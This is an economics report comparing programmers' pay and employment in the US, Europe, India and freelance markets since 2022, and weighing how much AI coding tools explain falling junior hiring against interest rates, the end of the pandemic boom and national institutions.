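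The British row starts from £49,430, which the law firm Kingsley Napley (2024) took from the 2023 earnings survey. On these figures, European pay has gained a little on American pay, but the different starting dates make Europe's growth look better by comparison. The American figures, from May 2022, include more of the period of high inflation. German prices rose by nearly 7% in 2022 and nearly 6% in 2023, and British prices by 8.7% in the year to April 2023. European programmers probably lost real pay in those years, so some of the later growth may only have made up for that loss.

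The British increase is also suspiciously large. The ONS warns that its figures reflect changes in who is employed as well as changes in earnings, so part of the increase may come from a change in the mix of workers. More recent data suggest that growth is uneven. In a survey of employers by the pay research firm IDR (2026), pay rose by 4% for data scientists and by 1% or less for test engineers, and hardly changed for software development managers. Inflation was 2.8%, so real pay fell for the last two groups.

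Other German sources seem to show faster growth but are poor measures of it. Developers with ten years' experience earned €5,260 a month in the 2025 figures of Herrberg and colleagues, up 10.5% from €4,760 in the previous edition, *Was verdienen Softwareentwickler/innen?* (2023). But Herrberg and colleagues raise older survey answers in line with collectively agreed wages, so some of the increase reflects what unions negotiated across the economy rather than what developers received. Stepstone's median for IT jobs rose from €58,000 to €66,750 in a year, but the company had changed its method, so the two numbers are not comparable.

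Even the direction of American pay depends on the occupation. Median weekly earnings of computer programmers, a smaller group than developers, rose by 15% between 2022 and 2025, according to FRED, about five percentage points more than prices. That series is noisy, so it is weaker evidence than the developers' median.

In Germany, as in the United States, programmers' pay has not grown faster than other workers' pay. German IT pay rose by 3.9% in 2024, while the median for all full-time employees rose by 5.7%, mainly because collective agreements raised wages. The overall median rose by another 5.1% in 2025, according to the Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Salaries for full-time employees rose significantly in 2025* (2026).

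The dollar's exchange rate has changed more than any of these real pay figures, except perhaps the British one. This alone can narrow the gap between a German salary of €73,164 and an American salary of $133,080 by seven percentage points. At the average 2022 rate of about $1.05 to the euro, the German salary was worth $76,800, or 42% less than the American one. At the May 2025 rate of about $1.13, it was worth $82,700, or 38% less, and at the $1.18 that Relocate.me used, $86,300, or 35% less.

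With *G* for the ratio of American to German pay in dollars and *e* for the dollar price of a euro, the change in the gap is

Δln G = Δln(US pay) − Δln(German pay) − Δln e

Between May 2024 and May 2025, American developers' pay rose by 2.2 log points, and the euro rose by about 4.5 against the dollar. If German developers' pay rose by 3.8 log points, as IT pay did in 2024, the gap in dollars narrowed by 3.8 + 4.5 − 2.2 = 6.1 log points. About three-quarters of that came from the currency. The stronger euro didn't directly benefit a German engineer who is paid and spends in euros, but it made German engineers more expensive for an American company with a Berlin office.

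The gap may instead have widened for the best-paid engineers, given the large gains at the top of the American scale and the rise in technology companies' shares. The German figures cannot show whether top engineers there kept up, because of the ceiling. Comparing total compensation over time would require records from companies that employ engineers of the same rank on both continents.

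## Jobs and pay for programmers in Europe since 2022

Employment of young programmers has weakened in parts of Europe since 2022, much as it has in the United States, while pay has changed little. But the evidence on programmers is thin, because most European studies cover everyone whose job is exposed to AI, from accountants to customer service staff. Results for that broader group differ even between neighbouring countries. The best data come from the Nordic countries, where employers report each employee's pay to the state every month and researchers can link those reports to the employee's occupation.

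### Denmark: AI users and non-users

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked workers whether they use AI instead of inferring it from their occupation. Working with Statistics Denmark, they invited 115,000 people in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, to a survey in late 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the roughly 25,000 complete responses to monthly records of earnings and hours up to December 2024, then compared people who used chatbots at work with those who did not, before and after ChatGPT's release.

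Chatbot users whose employers encouraged AI earned about 9% more than similar non-users, but they already had that lead before ChatGPT existed, and their earnings have grown no faster since. Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates rule out an average effect on earnings of more than 2% in either direction. They also found no effect among daily users or among people who said AI saved them more than an hour a day.

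Software developers are a good test because they report some of the largest time savings of the 11 occupations and negotiate pay with their own employers. Danish teachers report smaller savings, and central agreements set their pay. Neither group's earnings changed significantly. But the estimates for single occupations are much less precise than the overall estimate, so AI could have changed developers' pay by several per cent without the study detecting it.

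Comparing users with non-users also misses effects on the pay of both groups. Suppose AI makes the developers at one Danish bank 10% more productive. The bank only needs to match what other employers pay similar people, so its developers may not get larger raises than developers elsewhere. And if AI lowered every Danish developer's pay by 5%, the percentage gap between users and non-users would stay the same.

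Humlum and Vestergaard give several reasons to doubt that AI has had a large effect on the whole market. The 11 occupations together kept a stable share of about 20% of Danish earnings and hours, although a change for developers alone might not show in that total. When asked, 97.7% of chatbot users and 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not affected their earnings. These answers are weaker evidence, since few people know what raise they would have received without AI.

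The number of early-career jobs fell in several of the 11 occupations, including software development, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. Across all 11 occupations, the estimates rule out a fall of more than a third of a percentage point in the early-career share of staff at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. About 43% of workplaces encourage them, so their use of AI can explain a fall of at most 0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 percentage points in the overall share. That share actually fell by about 0.6 points, from about 8%. AI adoption could therefore explain at most nearly a quarter of the fall, though Humlum and Vestergaard call the part it could explain a small fraction.

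Employers may also have stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work later, whether or not they already encouraged staff to use it. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that this would bias their estimates towards zero.

The Danish results do not necessarily conflict with Raymond and Dillon's finding that firms hired fewer junior engineers after buying GitHub Copilot. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is a smaller step than buying a coding tool for a whole engineering department. Both studies' estimates for junior programmers are also imprecise.

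Among Danish chatbot users, 85% spent at least some of the time they saved on other tasks at work. Some of those tasks were new, and many of the new tasks in software development involved fitting AI tools into existing systems. Chatbot users were also more likely than non-users to have changed occupation, most clearly by moving into IT support, which requires no particular degree. This fits the idea that AI lets people with less training do technical work. The earnings of users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points more than those of other Danish workers, but people often change occupation for better pay, whether or not they use AI.

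### Sweden: interest rates before ChatGPT

Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, began raising interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out. In *Same Storm, Different Boats*, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026) used this gap to separate the effects of interest rates and AI on job advertisements. If higher interest rates caused advertisements to fall further in occupations exposed to AI than in others, the difference should have appeared in the spring, whereas a difference caused by AI should have appeared only after November.

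They counted 4.6 million advertisements on Sweden's largest recruitment site between January 2020 and February 2026, and estimated

ln(advertisements) = occupation effect + month effect + β₁ · High · Rates + β₂ · High · ChatGPT

*High* is 1 for the most exposed quarter of occupations, which includes software developers, and 0 for the rest. *Rates* is 1 from April 2022, and *ChatGPT* is 1 from December 2022. β₁ measures how far exposed occupations fell behind after the first rate rise, and β₂ measures any further fall after ChatGPT.

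Advertisements in exposed occupations fell by 12% relative to others after the rate rise (β₁ = −0.127) and by another 6% after ChatGPT's release (β₂ = −0.062), though the second estimate is not statistically significant. The Riksbank kept raising rates until September 2023, so part of that 6% could also be due to interest rates.

The first fall came too early for ChatGPT to have caused it, but that does not mean interest rates did. Lodefalk and colleagues found almost no correlation between an occupation's AI exposure and its sensitivity to interest rates. Higher rates should therefore have reduced advertisements about equally in exposed and unexposed occupations, which leaves the extra 12% unexplained. The end of the pandemic boom in technology hiring seems a better explanation. However, more of the fall comes after ChatGPT when exposure is measured with the judged ratings from *GPTs are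 GPTs*.

In occupations that people can do from home, the most relevant group for programmers, the change in Swedish job advertisements after ChatGPT was almost exactly zero. The further fall came in jobs that people cannot do from home, where advertisements dropped by 21%. Swedish advertisements therefore show little sign that ChatGPT reduced demand for developers as a whole.

Employment records, however, show a relative decline in jobs for young workers. Lodefalk and colleagues compared occupations more and less exposed to AI within the same employer. By the first half of 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quarter of occupations had fallen by 5.5% relative to other occupations. The fall was 4.9% at ages 26 to 30, while employment of people over 50 rose by 1.3%. Total employment was broadly stable, so the main change was in the ages of the workers.

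These percentages cover all exposed occupations. In Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026), Lodefalk says the decline is especially clear in software development and customer service, but gives no separate figure for either. The university's summary also puts the fall among the youngest workers at 6.5%, a percentage point more than the figure in the working paper. The main results do not cover pay.

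Before ChatGPT, young Swedes' employment had been growing faster in occupations exposed to AI than in others. Lodefalk and colleagues argue that this makes the later decline more striking. It could also mean that part of the decline reversed an earlier gain, as happened in the American payroll data. But a reversal probably doesn't explain the whole decline, because the sharp fall began only in 2024, well after the pandemic hiring boom had ended.

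### Norway and Finland

Norway has the clearest figures on programmers. Hernæs and Kostøl (2026), in *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, used records of all private-sector employees up to February 2026. They found that the number of software developers aged 21 to 30, relative to the population of that age, had fallen by about 18% since October 2022. The numbers aged 31 to 40 and 51 to 60 kept growing. The 18% fall is close to the 20% reported for American developers aged 22 to 25, a narrower age group.

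Hernæs and Kostøl found no such decline when they looked at all exposed occupations together. Employment of 21- to 30-year-olds grew about 2% more in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, with a confidence interval from −2% to +7%.

Both results can be true because programmers are a small part of the exposed group. Policy administrators and office clerks make up more than a quarter of all Norwegian workers in the top fifth for exposure, while the main category of software developers makes up 4%. Developers are more common among young private-sector workers, but that group also includes many people in sales and finance. If developers made up a tenth of it, an 18% fall in their number would lower the group's employment by less than 2%, too little to detect.

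The 18% is a raw change, not adjusted for what happened to the firms that employ developers. Such adjustments can make a large difference. In Sweden, Hernæs and Kostøl put the raw fall among young exposed workers at about 44%, while Lodefalk and colleagues found a fall of 5.5% within employers. Hernæs and Kostøl made similar within-firm comparisons in Norway, but only for exposed occupations as a group.

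The results are more worrying for a narrower age group, full-time workers aged 22 to 25, mostly at larger firms. Their employment in the most and least exposed occupations moved together until early 2025. A gap then opened, at about the time coding agents appeared, and reached 35 log points, or about 30%, by February 2026. The shortfall in the United States is 19%. But the European estimate rests on ten months of data and has wide margins of error, and the two groups of occupations had not followed parallel trends before ChatGPT. Hernæs and Kostøl describe the gap as an emerging pattern rather than an identified effect.

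Norwegian pay has changed only slightly. For the three age groups between 31 and 60, monthly earnings in the most exposed occupations grew between 1.3% and 1.8% more than in the least exposed occupations within the same firm. For workers aged 21 to 30, the difference of 0.2% was indistinguishable from zero. These earnings include bonuses and overtime, unlike those in the American payroll study. Because the comparison does not follow individuals, the small gain for older workers could come from a change in who was employed. The comparison also covers all exposed occupations, so developers' pay could have changed differently.

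Finland has no comparable figures for programmers. *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland* (Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) uses monthly records of about 1.3 million private-sector workers, up to September 2025, and finds no lasting gap in jobs or pay between occupations more and less exposed to AI. Finns tend to finish their studies later than Americans, so workers aged 26 to 30 may be the better match for American graduates in their early twenties. Employment in that Finnish age group fell, but by about as much in the least exposed occupations as in the most exposed.

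The Finnish paper's title is too strong if applied to every occupation. Norway also had no gap among exposed workers in their twenties as a group, but the number of young developers there fell sharply.

### The United Kingdom: fewer junior jobs and lower advertised pay

Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, found larger effects in British job advertisements and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025. Firms whose workforces were highly exposed to AI reduced employment by 4.5% and junior employment by 5.8%, according to the university's *New study reveals early impact of AI on job market in UK* (2025). Advertisements fell most steeply for technical jobs such as software engineering and data analysis, while those for sales representatives rose slightly.

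The 4.5% fall is for "maximally exposed" firms 18 months after ChatGPT's release, according to British Progress' *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story*. Hernæs and Kostøl report that employment was only 0.3% lower at a firm whose exposure was one standard deviation higher than another's. The typical British firm therefore changed much less than the 4.5% figure suggests.

Average pay at highly exposed firms rose by more than £1,300, even though advertised salaries in highly exposed occupations fell by £2,951, or 6.3%. The average rose mainly because these firms employed fewer juniors, who earn less.

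Average advertised pay could also have fallen partly because high-paying employers posted fewer jobs. For example, if employers advertise 50 jobs in an occupation at £60,000 and 50 at £40,000, the average is £50,000. If the better-paying employers withdraw 20 of their advertisements, the average falls 5% to £47,500, although nobody has lowered an offer. A shift like this may have happened, because employment fell by 9.6% at high-paying firms and hardly at all at low-paying ones. Official median pay for British programmers, which covers people already in jobs, rose after 2023.

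Even so, the fall in advertised pay in Britain is the strongest sign in Europe that AI may be affecting the pay employers offer. The American payroll data show no weakness in young recruits' starting pay, so the British result needs to be checked against records of what new employees were actually paid.

Klein Teeselink said in an interview with Singh (2026), *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, that the British findings could simply reflect uncertainty. Firms that do not know whether they will need people in a few years may put off hiring, even if they have not yet automated anything. If so, junior hiring could recover once employers know better what AI can do, or fall further if AI turns out to do the work well.

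Other British evidence points to a smaller drop in hiring. According to *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025), job postings in the second quarter of 2025 were 5.5% lower than if pre-ChatGPT hiring patterns had continued. The extra pay for tasks exposed to AI was about 12% lower in 2023/24 than in 2017. Much of that decline could have happened before ChatGPT, because the comparison starts five years earlier.

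In *Canaries in the column?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Schlicht (2026) compared online job advertisements across 26 broad occupational groups up to early 2026. Advertisements fell by 15% in the third of groups most exposed to AI, 10% in the middle third and 6% in the least exposed third. They fell most in customer service (23%) and administrative work (22%). The 26 groups are too broad to isolate programmers. Schlicht considers it premature to attribute the difference to AI, because remote work, higher labour costs and the end of over-hiring affected many of the same jobs at about the same time.

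### Developer vacancies in Germany

German job advertisements have also fallen more for junior developers than for senior ones. In heise online's *Developer jobs under AI pressure?*, an interview that followed the American payroll study, Virginia Sondergeld, an economist at the job site Indeed, said that advertised jobs in software development had fallen by about 37% since 2020. Junior positions were down 54% and senior ones 15%. If there had been equal numbers of the two in 2020, juniors would now make up 35% of the total.

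Sondergeld said that the decline began in spring 2022, before generative AI was widely available, and that junior and senior vacancies had already been following different trends before then. This makes the weak economy a likelier cause of the initial fall than AI. AI could still have slowed the recovery, but a comparison with 2020 cannot show how much of the 54% came before ChatGPT.

German research on the wider workforce, not just programmers, suggests a similar division by experience. Storm, Gonschor and Schmidt found no meaningful job losses from AI on average, but gains for workers with deep expertise and a higher risk of displacement for those without it, as Kauhanen and Rouvinen describe. German IT pay rose slightly in real terms in 2024, which does not suggest a collapse in demand for people already in the occupation.

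Salary data from other countries can easily be mistaken for European data because large data companies cover several countries. Magrini (2026), in *Is AI the end for Software Engineering?*, used data from the labour-market company Lightcast and found that the median advertised salary for software engineers had risen steadily for a decade, to more than $150,000. Magrini names no country, but a median that high, in dollars, almost certainly describes the United States. The figure does not show whether German or French employers have raised their offers.

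### Pay for programmers who build AI

European programmers who build AI systems earned more than other programmers even before ChatGPT. *Are Artificial Intelligence (AI) Skills a Reward or a Gamble?* (Pouliakas, Santangelo and Dupire, 2025) uses a survey of 46,213 workers in the EU, Norway and Iceland to compare people who write programs using AI methods, such as machine learning, with programmers who do not. The AI programmers earned significantly more, and a large part of the gap remained after accounting for differences in the workers and their jobs.

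AI programmers' pay also varied more, partly because more of it depended on performance. Those with a high average income may therefore be less certain of what they will earn.

The survey took place in spring 2021, so it cannot show whether the AI boom has since raised the premium. It probably also counts too many people as AI programmers. It classed 7.9% of workers with at least an upper-secondary education as AI programmers, whereas an estimate by Green and Lamby, which Pouliakas and colleagues cite, put the AI workforce at 0.34% of employment in OECD countries. The definitions differ, but hardly by enough to explain the gap. If some respondents merely used software with AI in it, the true premium for specialists could be larger than the survey suggests.

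Employers now commonly seek AI skills when hiring developers. In Germany, these skills appear in 18.2% of software development advertisements, compared with about 3% of all advertisements, according to heise online. As in the United States, not all of those employers want specialists.

### Do European institutions explain the pattern?

In Europe, collective agreements make it hard to cut pay and dismissal laws make it expensive to cut staff, so an employer that needs fewer programmers can more easily stop hiring. If these rules explain what has happened since 2022, pay should have changed little, and employment should have fallen mostly among young people, with the largest falls in countries with the strictest dismissal laws.

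One large study supports the last of these predictions. Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey analysed hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). Postings in occupations with many automatable tasks fell by 6.1% on average after ChatGPT's release, and by more in countries with stricter employment protection. Their explanation is that firms unsure what AI will be able to do avoid hiring people they might later struggle to dismiss.

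Swedish law generally requires employers who make staff redundant to protect those with the longest service. Lodefalk and colleagues acknowledge that this could account for part of the difference between young and old workers.

Employment records from individual countries fit the theory much less well. The table orders countries roughly by how hard it is to dismiss workers.

| Country | Dismissal protection | Young workers' jobs | Pay in exposed jobs |
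|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Very weak | 19% shortfall in exposed jobs, developers down about 20% | Little change |
| United Kingdom | Fairly weak | Junior jobs down 5.8% at the most exposed firms | Advertised pay down 6.3% |
| Denmark | Fairly weak | Down in several occupations, no link found to employers' AI use | No effect above 2% for AI users |
| Finland | About average | No gap by exposure | No gap by exposure |
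| Norway | Strong | Developers aged 21–30 down 18%, no gap across exposed jobs | Flat for the young, up 1–2% for older workers |
| Sweden | Strong, favours long service | Down 5.5% in exposed jobs within employers | – |

Kauhanen and Rouvinen suggest that employment protection may explain why the United States has one of the largest shortfalls of young workers and Finland has none. Protection is weakest in the United States, whereas Finland has stricter rules, so Finnish firms would respond to AI with hiring freezes and retraining instead of dismissals. But a hiring freeze hurts young people most, so it should have produced the shortfall that Kauhanen and Rouvinen did not find in Finland. They also point out that Denmark has weak protection but no shortfall like the American one.

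*Across the Atlantic* (Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, 2026) compared large firms in the United States and the European Union from January 2021 to October 2025, using data compiled from online CVs. It found that early-career employment in jobs exposed to AI fell by similar amounts in both places, after controlling for firm-wide shocks. This is evidence against institutions having a large effect, at least at big employers, but it does not show whether French developers, for example, fared differently from German ones.

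Bagnoli and colleagues based their measure of exposure partly on the tone of news coverage about AI and particular jobs. Newspapers write about AI replacing junior programmers partly because companies have stopped hiring them, so a high exposure score could be a result of job losses rather than a sign of what caused them. The measure agrees reasonably well with the older judged ratings, which limits this problem.

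The evidence on pay supports the institutional explanation even less. Hernæs and Kostøl suggest that Norway's sector agreements, which set minimum pay, push employers to adjust jobs rather than wages. That is plausible for Norway, but American employers have few such agreements for programmers, and programmers' pay has not moved much in the United States either. In Denmark, the result for pay was the same for software developers who negotiate individually and teachers on collective scales. Individual Danish workers' earnings also vary a great deal from year to year, so pay there is not generally frozen.

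If pay has been stable mainly because employers everywhere avoid cutting salaries, European institutions explain only a little of that stability. AI could also be raising pay in some jobs and lowering it in others, with the effects cancelling out. King's College London reports that, in the 39-country study, wages fell in jobs where AI could do the expert part, such as junior software engineering, and rose in jobs where it took over the routine part.

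### Weaker growth and later adoption

Much of Europe had a weaker economy than the United States after 2022. Germany's output shrank in both 2023 and 2024, while US output grew by nearly 3% a year. Germany's weak economy can help explain why employers there advertised so few developer jobs, but a weak economy should also hurt young workers in occupations that AI hardly affects.

Norway offers a rough test of whether high interest rates explain the fall in the number of young developers. Its central bank raised rates from zero in September 2021 to 4.5% by January 2024, which should have hurt construction badly. Yet the number of electricians aged 21 to 30 ended close to its October 2022 level, while the number of young developers fell by 18%. High interest rates alone therefore do not explain the fall. A correction after the pandemic boom in digital services might, because it would have affected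 software much more than electrical work.

Some young people may also have chosen not to become programmers. Kauhanen and Rouvinen describe a study by Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter, which found that young people in Switzerland searched less for apprenticeships requiring strong cognitive and language skills after ChatGPT's release. The number of signed contracts did not fall immediately. If would-be programmers reacted the same way, there would be fewer young developers, but their starting pay would rise. The fall in advertised pay in Britain suggests that weaker demand has mattered more than any drop in supply, at least there.

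Later adoption could explain why some European effects are small or recent. At the end of 2024, German and French programmers were perhaps six to nine months behind Americans in using AI. That lag might delay a fall in junior hiring, but it doesn't easily explain the Finnish results. By September 2025, Finnish employers should have been using AI about as much as American employers were around the start of that year, when the shortfall of young American workers was already clear.

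Surveys also suggest that the Nordic countries were not far behind the United States in access to AI. In Finland, the share of employed people who used generative AI at work rose from 20% in 2024 to 37% in 2025. In one American survey, use at work was 46% in mid-2025 and 36% that December, a fall that reflects survey noise more than a change among American workers. Norway has some of the highest AI use in the world, yet its gap among 22- to 25-year-olds opened later than Sweden's. None of these surveys measures how much code AI writes, so Nordic programmers could still have been slower to hand whole tasks to AI.

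Most of these studies use data that end too early to show the effects of coding agents. The Danish records end in December 2024 and the Swedish employment records in June 2025, both before large companies could buy the enterprise version of Claude Code. The Finnish data end a month after that version launched. Only the Norwegian records extend well beyond the launch, and by then the gap among the youngest workers was growing quickly.

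## Programmers in India and on online freelance markets

India's large IT services firms sell programming to foreign clients at a fraction of American or European pay. They now hire far fewer graduates than in 2022–23, but their starting salaries had stopped rising by about 2008, long before AI coding tools existed. On freelance websites, demand for work that AI can do fell within months of ChatGPT's release. It is much harder to tell whether freelance programmers now earn less for the same job.

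### Does AI make offshoring more or less attractive?

AI coding tools could make engineers in India more useful to foreign companies. An engineer in Bengaluru who doesn't understand why a payment system rejects certain cards can get an answer at once from a tool with access to the code, instead of waiting for colleagues in Chicago to wake up. Raymond and Dillon point out that the tools can also ease language barriers, and that help with unfamiliar systems may matter most to offshore engineers, who hear less of what people at headquarters know informally.

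On the other hand, work that companies can send abroad can often be specified in writing, and AI does that kind of work well. Companies may also find it easier to cut hiring abroad, where they face less social pressure and reputational risk.

Suppose an engineer in India costs $40,000 a year and takes up another $30,000 worth of colleagues' time at headquarters. If AI halves that time, the total cost falls from $70,000 to $55,000, which is a good reason to hire more people in India. But if a coding agent costs $10,000 a year and takes up the original $30,000 worth of colleagues' time, it does the same work for $40,000. The engineer is cheaper only if supervising the agent costs more than $45,000 a year.

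Raymond and Dillon tested which effect is larger among the 4,509 companies in their Copilot study that had staff in India. They compared each company's hiring in India with its hiring in its home country a year after the contract reviews that made companies more likely to buy Copilot.

| Effect of a contract review after a year | India | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Change in technical hires, in logarithms | −0.060 | −0.029 |
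| 95% interval, in percent | −35% to +36% | −13% to +8% |
| Companies behind the estimate | 2,368 | 4,434 |
| Change in the chance of hiring anyone technical in a quarter | +2.9 points | +1.6 points |

These estimates are too imprecise to tell the two locations apart. Raymond and Dillon note that hiring may have slowed more in India, but I give that little weight. The −0.060 estimate covers only quarters in which a company hired at least one technical worker in India, and the average company does so in about 25% of quarters. The share of such quarters rose slightly after a review, though that change is also indistinguishable from zero.

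The test also covers only the companies' own employees. If an American bank cancels a contract with an Indian IT services firm, the bank's hiring in India doesn't change.

### Hiring at the Indian IT services firms

The five largest of these firms are Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra, which together employ more than a million people. They added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, up from 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). The increase looks larger because TCS's decision in 2025 to lay off nearly 20,000 people lowered that year's figure. TCS's workforce has since grown for three quarters in a row, to 598,056, as Dhruvaraj (2026) reports in *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers*. Wipro's workforce shrank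 in the latest quarter.

Demand for Indian IT firms' services is weak. EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* reports that HCLTech's revenue grew 2.3% in the quarter to September 2026, the fastest of the four firms, while Wipro's did not grow. Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) attributes the weakness to AI's effect on prices and productivity, as well as to economic uncertainty and geopolitical tension.

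Analysts disagree about whether AI has changed how many people these firms need. In *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past* (Sangeetha G, 2026), Aditya Jhaver of the rating agency Crisil argues that AI is breaking the link between revenue and hiring because clients now ask for the same results with fewer people. Gaurav Vasu of the research firm UnearthInsight told Business Standard that headcount still grows roughly in line with revenue, at a few percent a year.

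Both could be right about AI's effect on jobs. Suppose a client pays for 100 engineers by the hour, and AI lets 80 do the work. If the client then pays for only 80, the firm's revenue and its staff on the contract both fall by 20%, so revenue per employee stays the same even though AI has eliminated 20 jobs. Revenue per employee rises only if the firm keeps some of the savings, as it might under a fixed-price contract. Steady revenue per employee is therefore poor evidence that AI has had no effect.

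HCLTech's revenue seems to have grown without an increase in staff. ANI's *HCLTech Workforce Declines 3,292 in Q1* (2026) reports that revenue in April–June 2026 was 13.9% higher than a year earlier, while the number of employees fell by 3,292, or 1.4%, during the quarter. But the revenue figure is in rupees, and any fall in the rupee raises the rupee value of what foreign clients pay. HCLTech also added staff in the following quarter.

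### Which jobs Indian firms are cutting

In the United States and much of Europe, the losses since 2022 have fallen mainly on beginners, but recent graduates made up 60–65% of the Indian firms' net new staff in the first half of the 2026–27 financial year, according to UnearthInsight. By September, Infosys had taken on 8,000 of the 20,000 graduates it planned to hire. TCS had made 25,000 offers to graduates by April and said that any more would depend on demand, as Malik (2026) reports in *TCS made 25,000 fresher offers for FY27; future hiring depends on demand*.

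Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, says the pressure is greatest on people with five to 12 years' experience in application maintenance, manual testing and technical support. Firms are laying off more of these people than they replace, which Sharma attributes partly to AI doing routine work. Sharma says hiring for AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and specialised engineering is growing by about 16% a year, while IT hiring overall has fallen by 3%.

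Cost may explain why India differs. A mid-career tester earns several times as much as a graduate, so a firm that can automate testing saves more by dismissing the tester than the graduate. An American engineer with ten years' experience is more likely to have design responsibilities that AI does not take over. However, the Indian evidence here comes from one staffing executive, and payroll records by age would be a much better test.

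An earlier, larger cut had already hit graduates hardest. Sharma reports in ThePrint's *TCS, Infosys to Wipro* that the industry hired 600,000 graduates in 2022–23 but only 150,000 in the latest hiring round as of 2025, and links the fall to the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The recent intake looks healthy only compared with that low level.

The five firms' headcounts also exclude staff at foreign companies' own engineering centres in India, which the industry calls global capability centres. In 2021–22, about 58% of the companies in Raymond and Dillon's full sample had technical staff there. According to Prokerala's *AI job salaries surge 23 pc since 2024* (2026), the job site foundit reports that these centres are expanding in Hyderabad and help make Bengaluru the country's best-paying city for AI work. If a bank moves work from Infosys to its own centre, Infosys may shrink while the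 number of programmers in India stays the same.

Work can also move the other way. In October 2026, TCS announced that it would take over the American retailer Best Buy's centre in India. If the staff move too, TCS's headcount will rise even though no jobs have been created. Without a count of the centres' staff, the five firms' figures cannot show whether India is gaining or losing programming jobs overall.

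American visa policy has visibly affected hiring, mainly outside India. Business Standard reports that tougher rules pushed Indian IT firms to use more local subcontractors because they could send fewer of their own staff to the United States. TCS's finance chief instead attributed its higher spending on subcontractors to an immediate need for particular skills. HCLTech and Infosys expected their spending on subcontractors to stay stable.

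### Starting pay for Indian graduates

Indian employers quote annual salaries in lakh (one lakh is 100,000 rupees). Graduates in science and engineering started on 2 to 2.5 lakh in 2014 and 3 to 3.5 lakh in 2025, according to Sharma. The midpoint of the range rose by 44%, but consumer prices rose by about two-thirds, so real starting pay fell by roughly 13%.

Pay at the largest firms has been flat for longer. People Matters reports a former recruit's recollection that TCS offered about 3.1 lakh in 2008 and Infosys about 2.8 lakh. Business Today (2026) gives a similar figure for TCS in 2007, 3.16 lakh, though its source is a Reddit post. A university placement notice, RGUKT's *TCS All India NQT Hiring 2026* (2026), lists pay of 3.40 lakh for TCS's basic graduate track in February 2026. Prices have roughly tripled since 2008, so TCS's starting pay has fallen by more than 60% in real terms.

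TCS also has two better-paid tracks for graduates who do well in its entrance test. Pay on these tracks has hardly risen either, judging by TCS's 2026 offers and those on an earlier company recruitment page.

| TCS graduate track | About 2024 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic ("Ninja") | 3.36 lakh | 3.40 lakh | +1% |
| Digital | 7.0 lakh | 7.09–7.30 lakh | +1% to +4% |
| Prime | 9.0 lakh | 9.09–9.30 lakh | +1% to +3% |

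AI cannot have started a freeze that began in about 2008. The main cause is probably the supply of graduates. India produces about 1.5 million engineering graduates a year, and TeamLease expected only a tenth of them to find a job in 2024. Amit Basole, an economist at Azim Premji University, told ThePrint that no employer would raise pay while it could get the workers it wanted. Data For India's *Salary freeze* found that average real income from salaried work had fallen over a decade across India, not just in IT.

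With so many applicants, starting pay is a poor guide to demand. It did not rise sharply when the industry hired 600,000 graduates in a year or collapse when hiring fell by three-quarters. In the simple model of pay, this fits a very elastic supply of labour, where employers adjust to changes in demand almost entirely through the number of jobs. Even if AI sharply reduced demand for Indian graduates, their starting salaries might barely move.

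The falling rupee has made these graduates much cheaper for foreign clients. A salary of 3.1 lakh rupees was worth about $7,100 in 2008, at 43.5 rupees to the dollar, while 3.4 lakh is worth about $3,800 at 90 rupees. Hourly rates for outsourced work have also dropped, from $40 to $20–25 over a decade, according to The Bridge Chronicle's *CEO Salaries Rise, India's IT freshmen Experiencing a Decade of Similar Events*. Clients have therefore probably received much of the benefit of cheaper Indian labour.

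Experienced staff have done better at some firms. In the 2024–25 financial year, median pay rose by 6.3% at TCS and 9.6% at Infosys but fell at Wipro and Tech Mahindra, according to People Matters' *Wipro and Tech Mahindra salaries fall*. Prices rose by nearly 5%. The article links the falls to lower-paid recruits, the opposite of the American composition effect.

Pay for AI specialists rose by 23% between 2024 and 2026, according to foundit, while pay in IT services stagnated. Specialists with up to three years' experience earn 8.9 to 15.4 lakh, compared with an entry range of 2.7 to 5.1 lakh in IT services. The two groups may have very different qualifications, so a TCS recruit who learned machine learning would not necessarily triple their salary.

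### Freelance work after ChatGPT

On freelance sites such as Upwork, freelancers bid for jobs that clients post, and the two sides agree on a fixed price or an hourly rate. Pay is set separately for each job, so there is no existing salary to cut. If salaried programmers' pay has held up only because employers avoid cutting it, freelance programmers' pay should already have dropped.

Most studies of freelance sites compare work that AI can do with work that it can't, before and after November 2022. According to Schaal's *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that Upwork freelancers in exposed occupations lost 2% of their orders and 5% of their earnings. This implies that they earned about 3% less per job (0.95/0.98), as we would expect if prices are flexible, although the jobs may also have become smaller. But *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates,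 and evidence* (2025) describes these results as covering writing services, so they are only indirect evidence about programmers.

The best-known estimate for programming is of the number of jobs. Demirci and colleagues compared postings on a large platform for work that AI could automate with postings for more manual work. After ChatGPT's release, demand relative to the manual work fell by 30% for writing, 21% for software and web development, and 10% for engineering, according to the same review. Some of the software decline may be due to the wider technology slump, which would have affected freelance programming more than manual jobs, but the slump is a poor explanation for the larger fall in writing.

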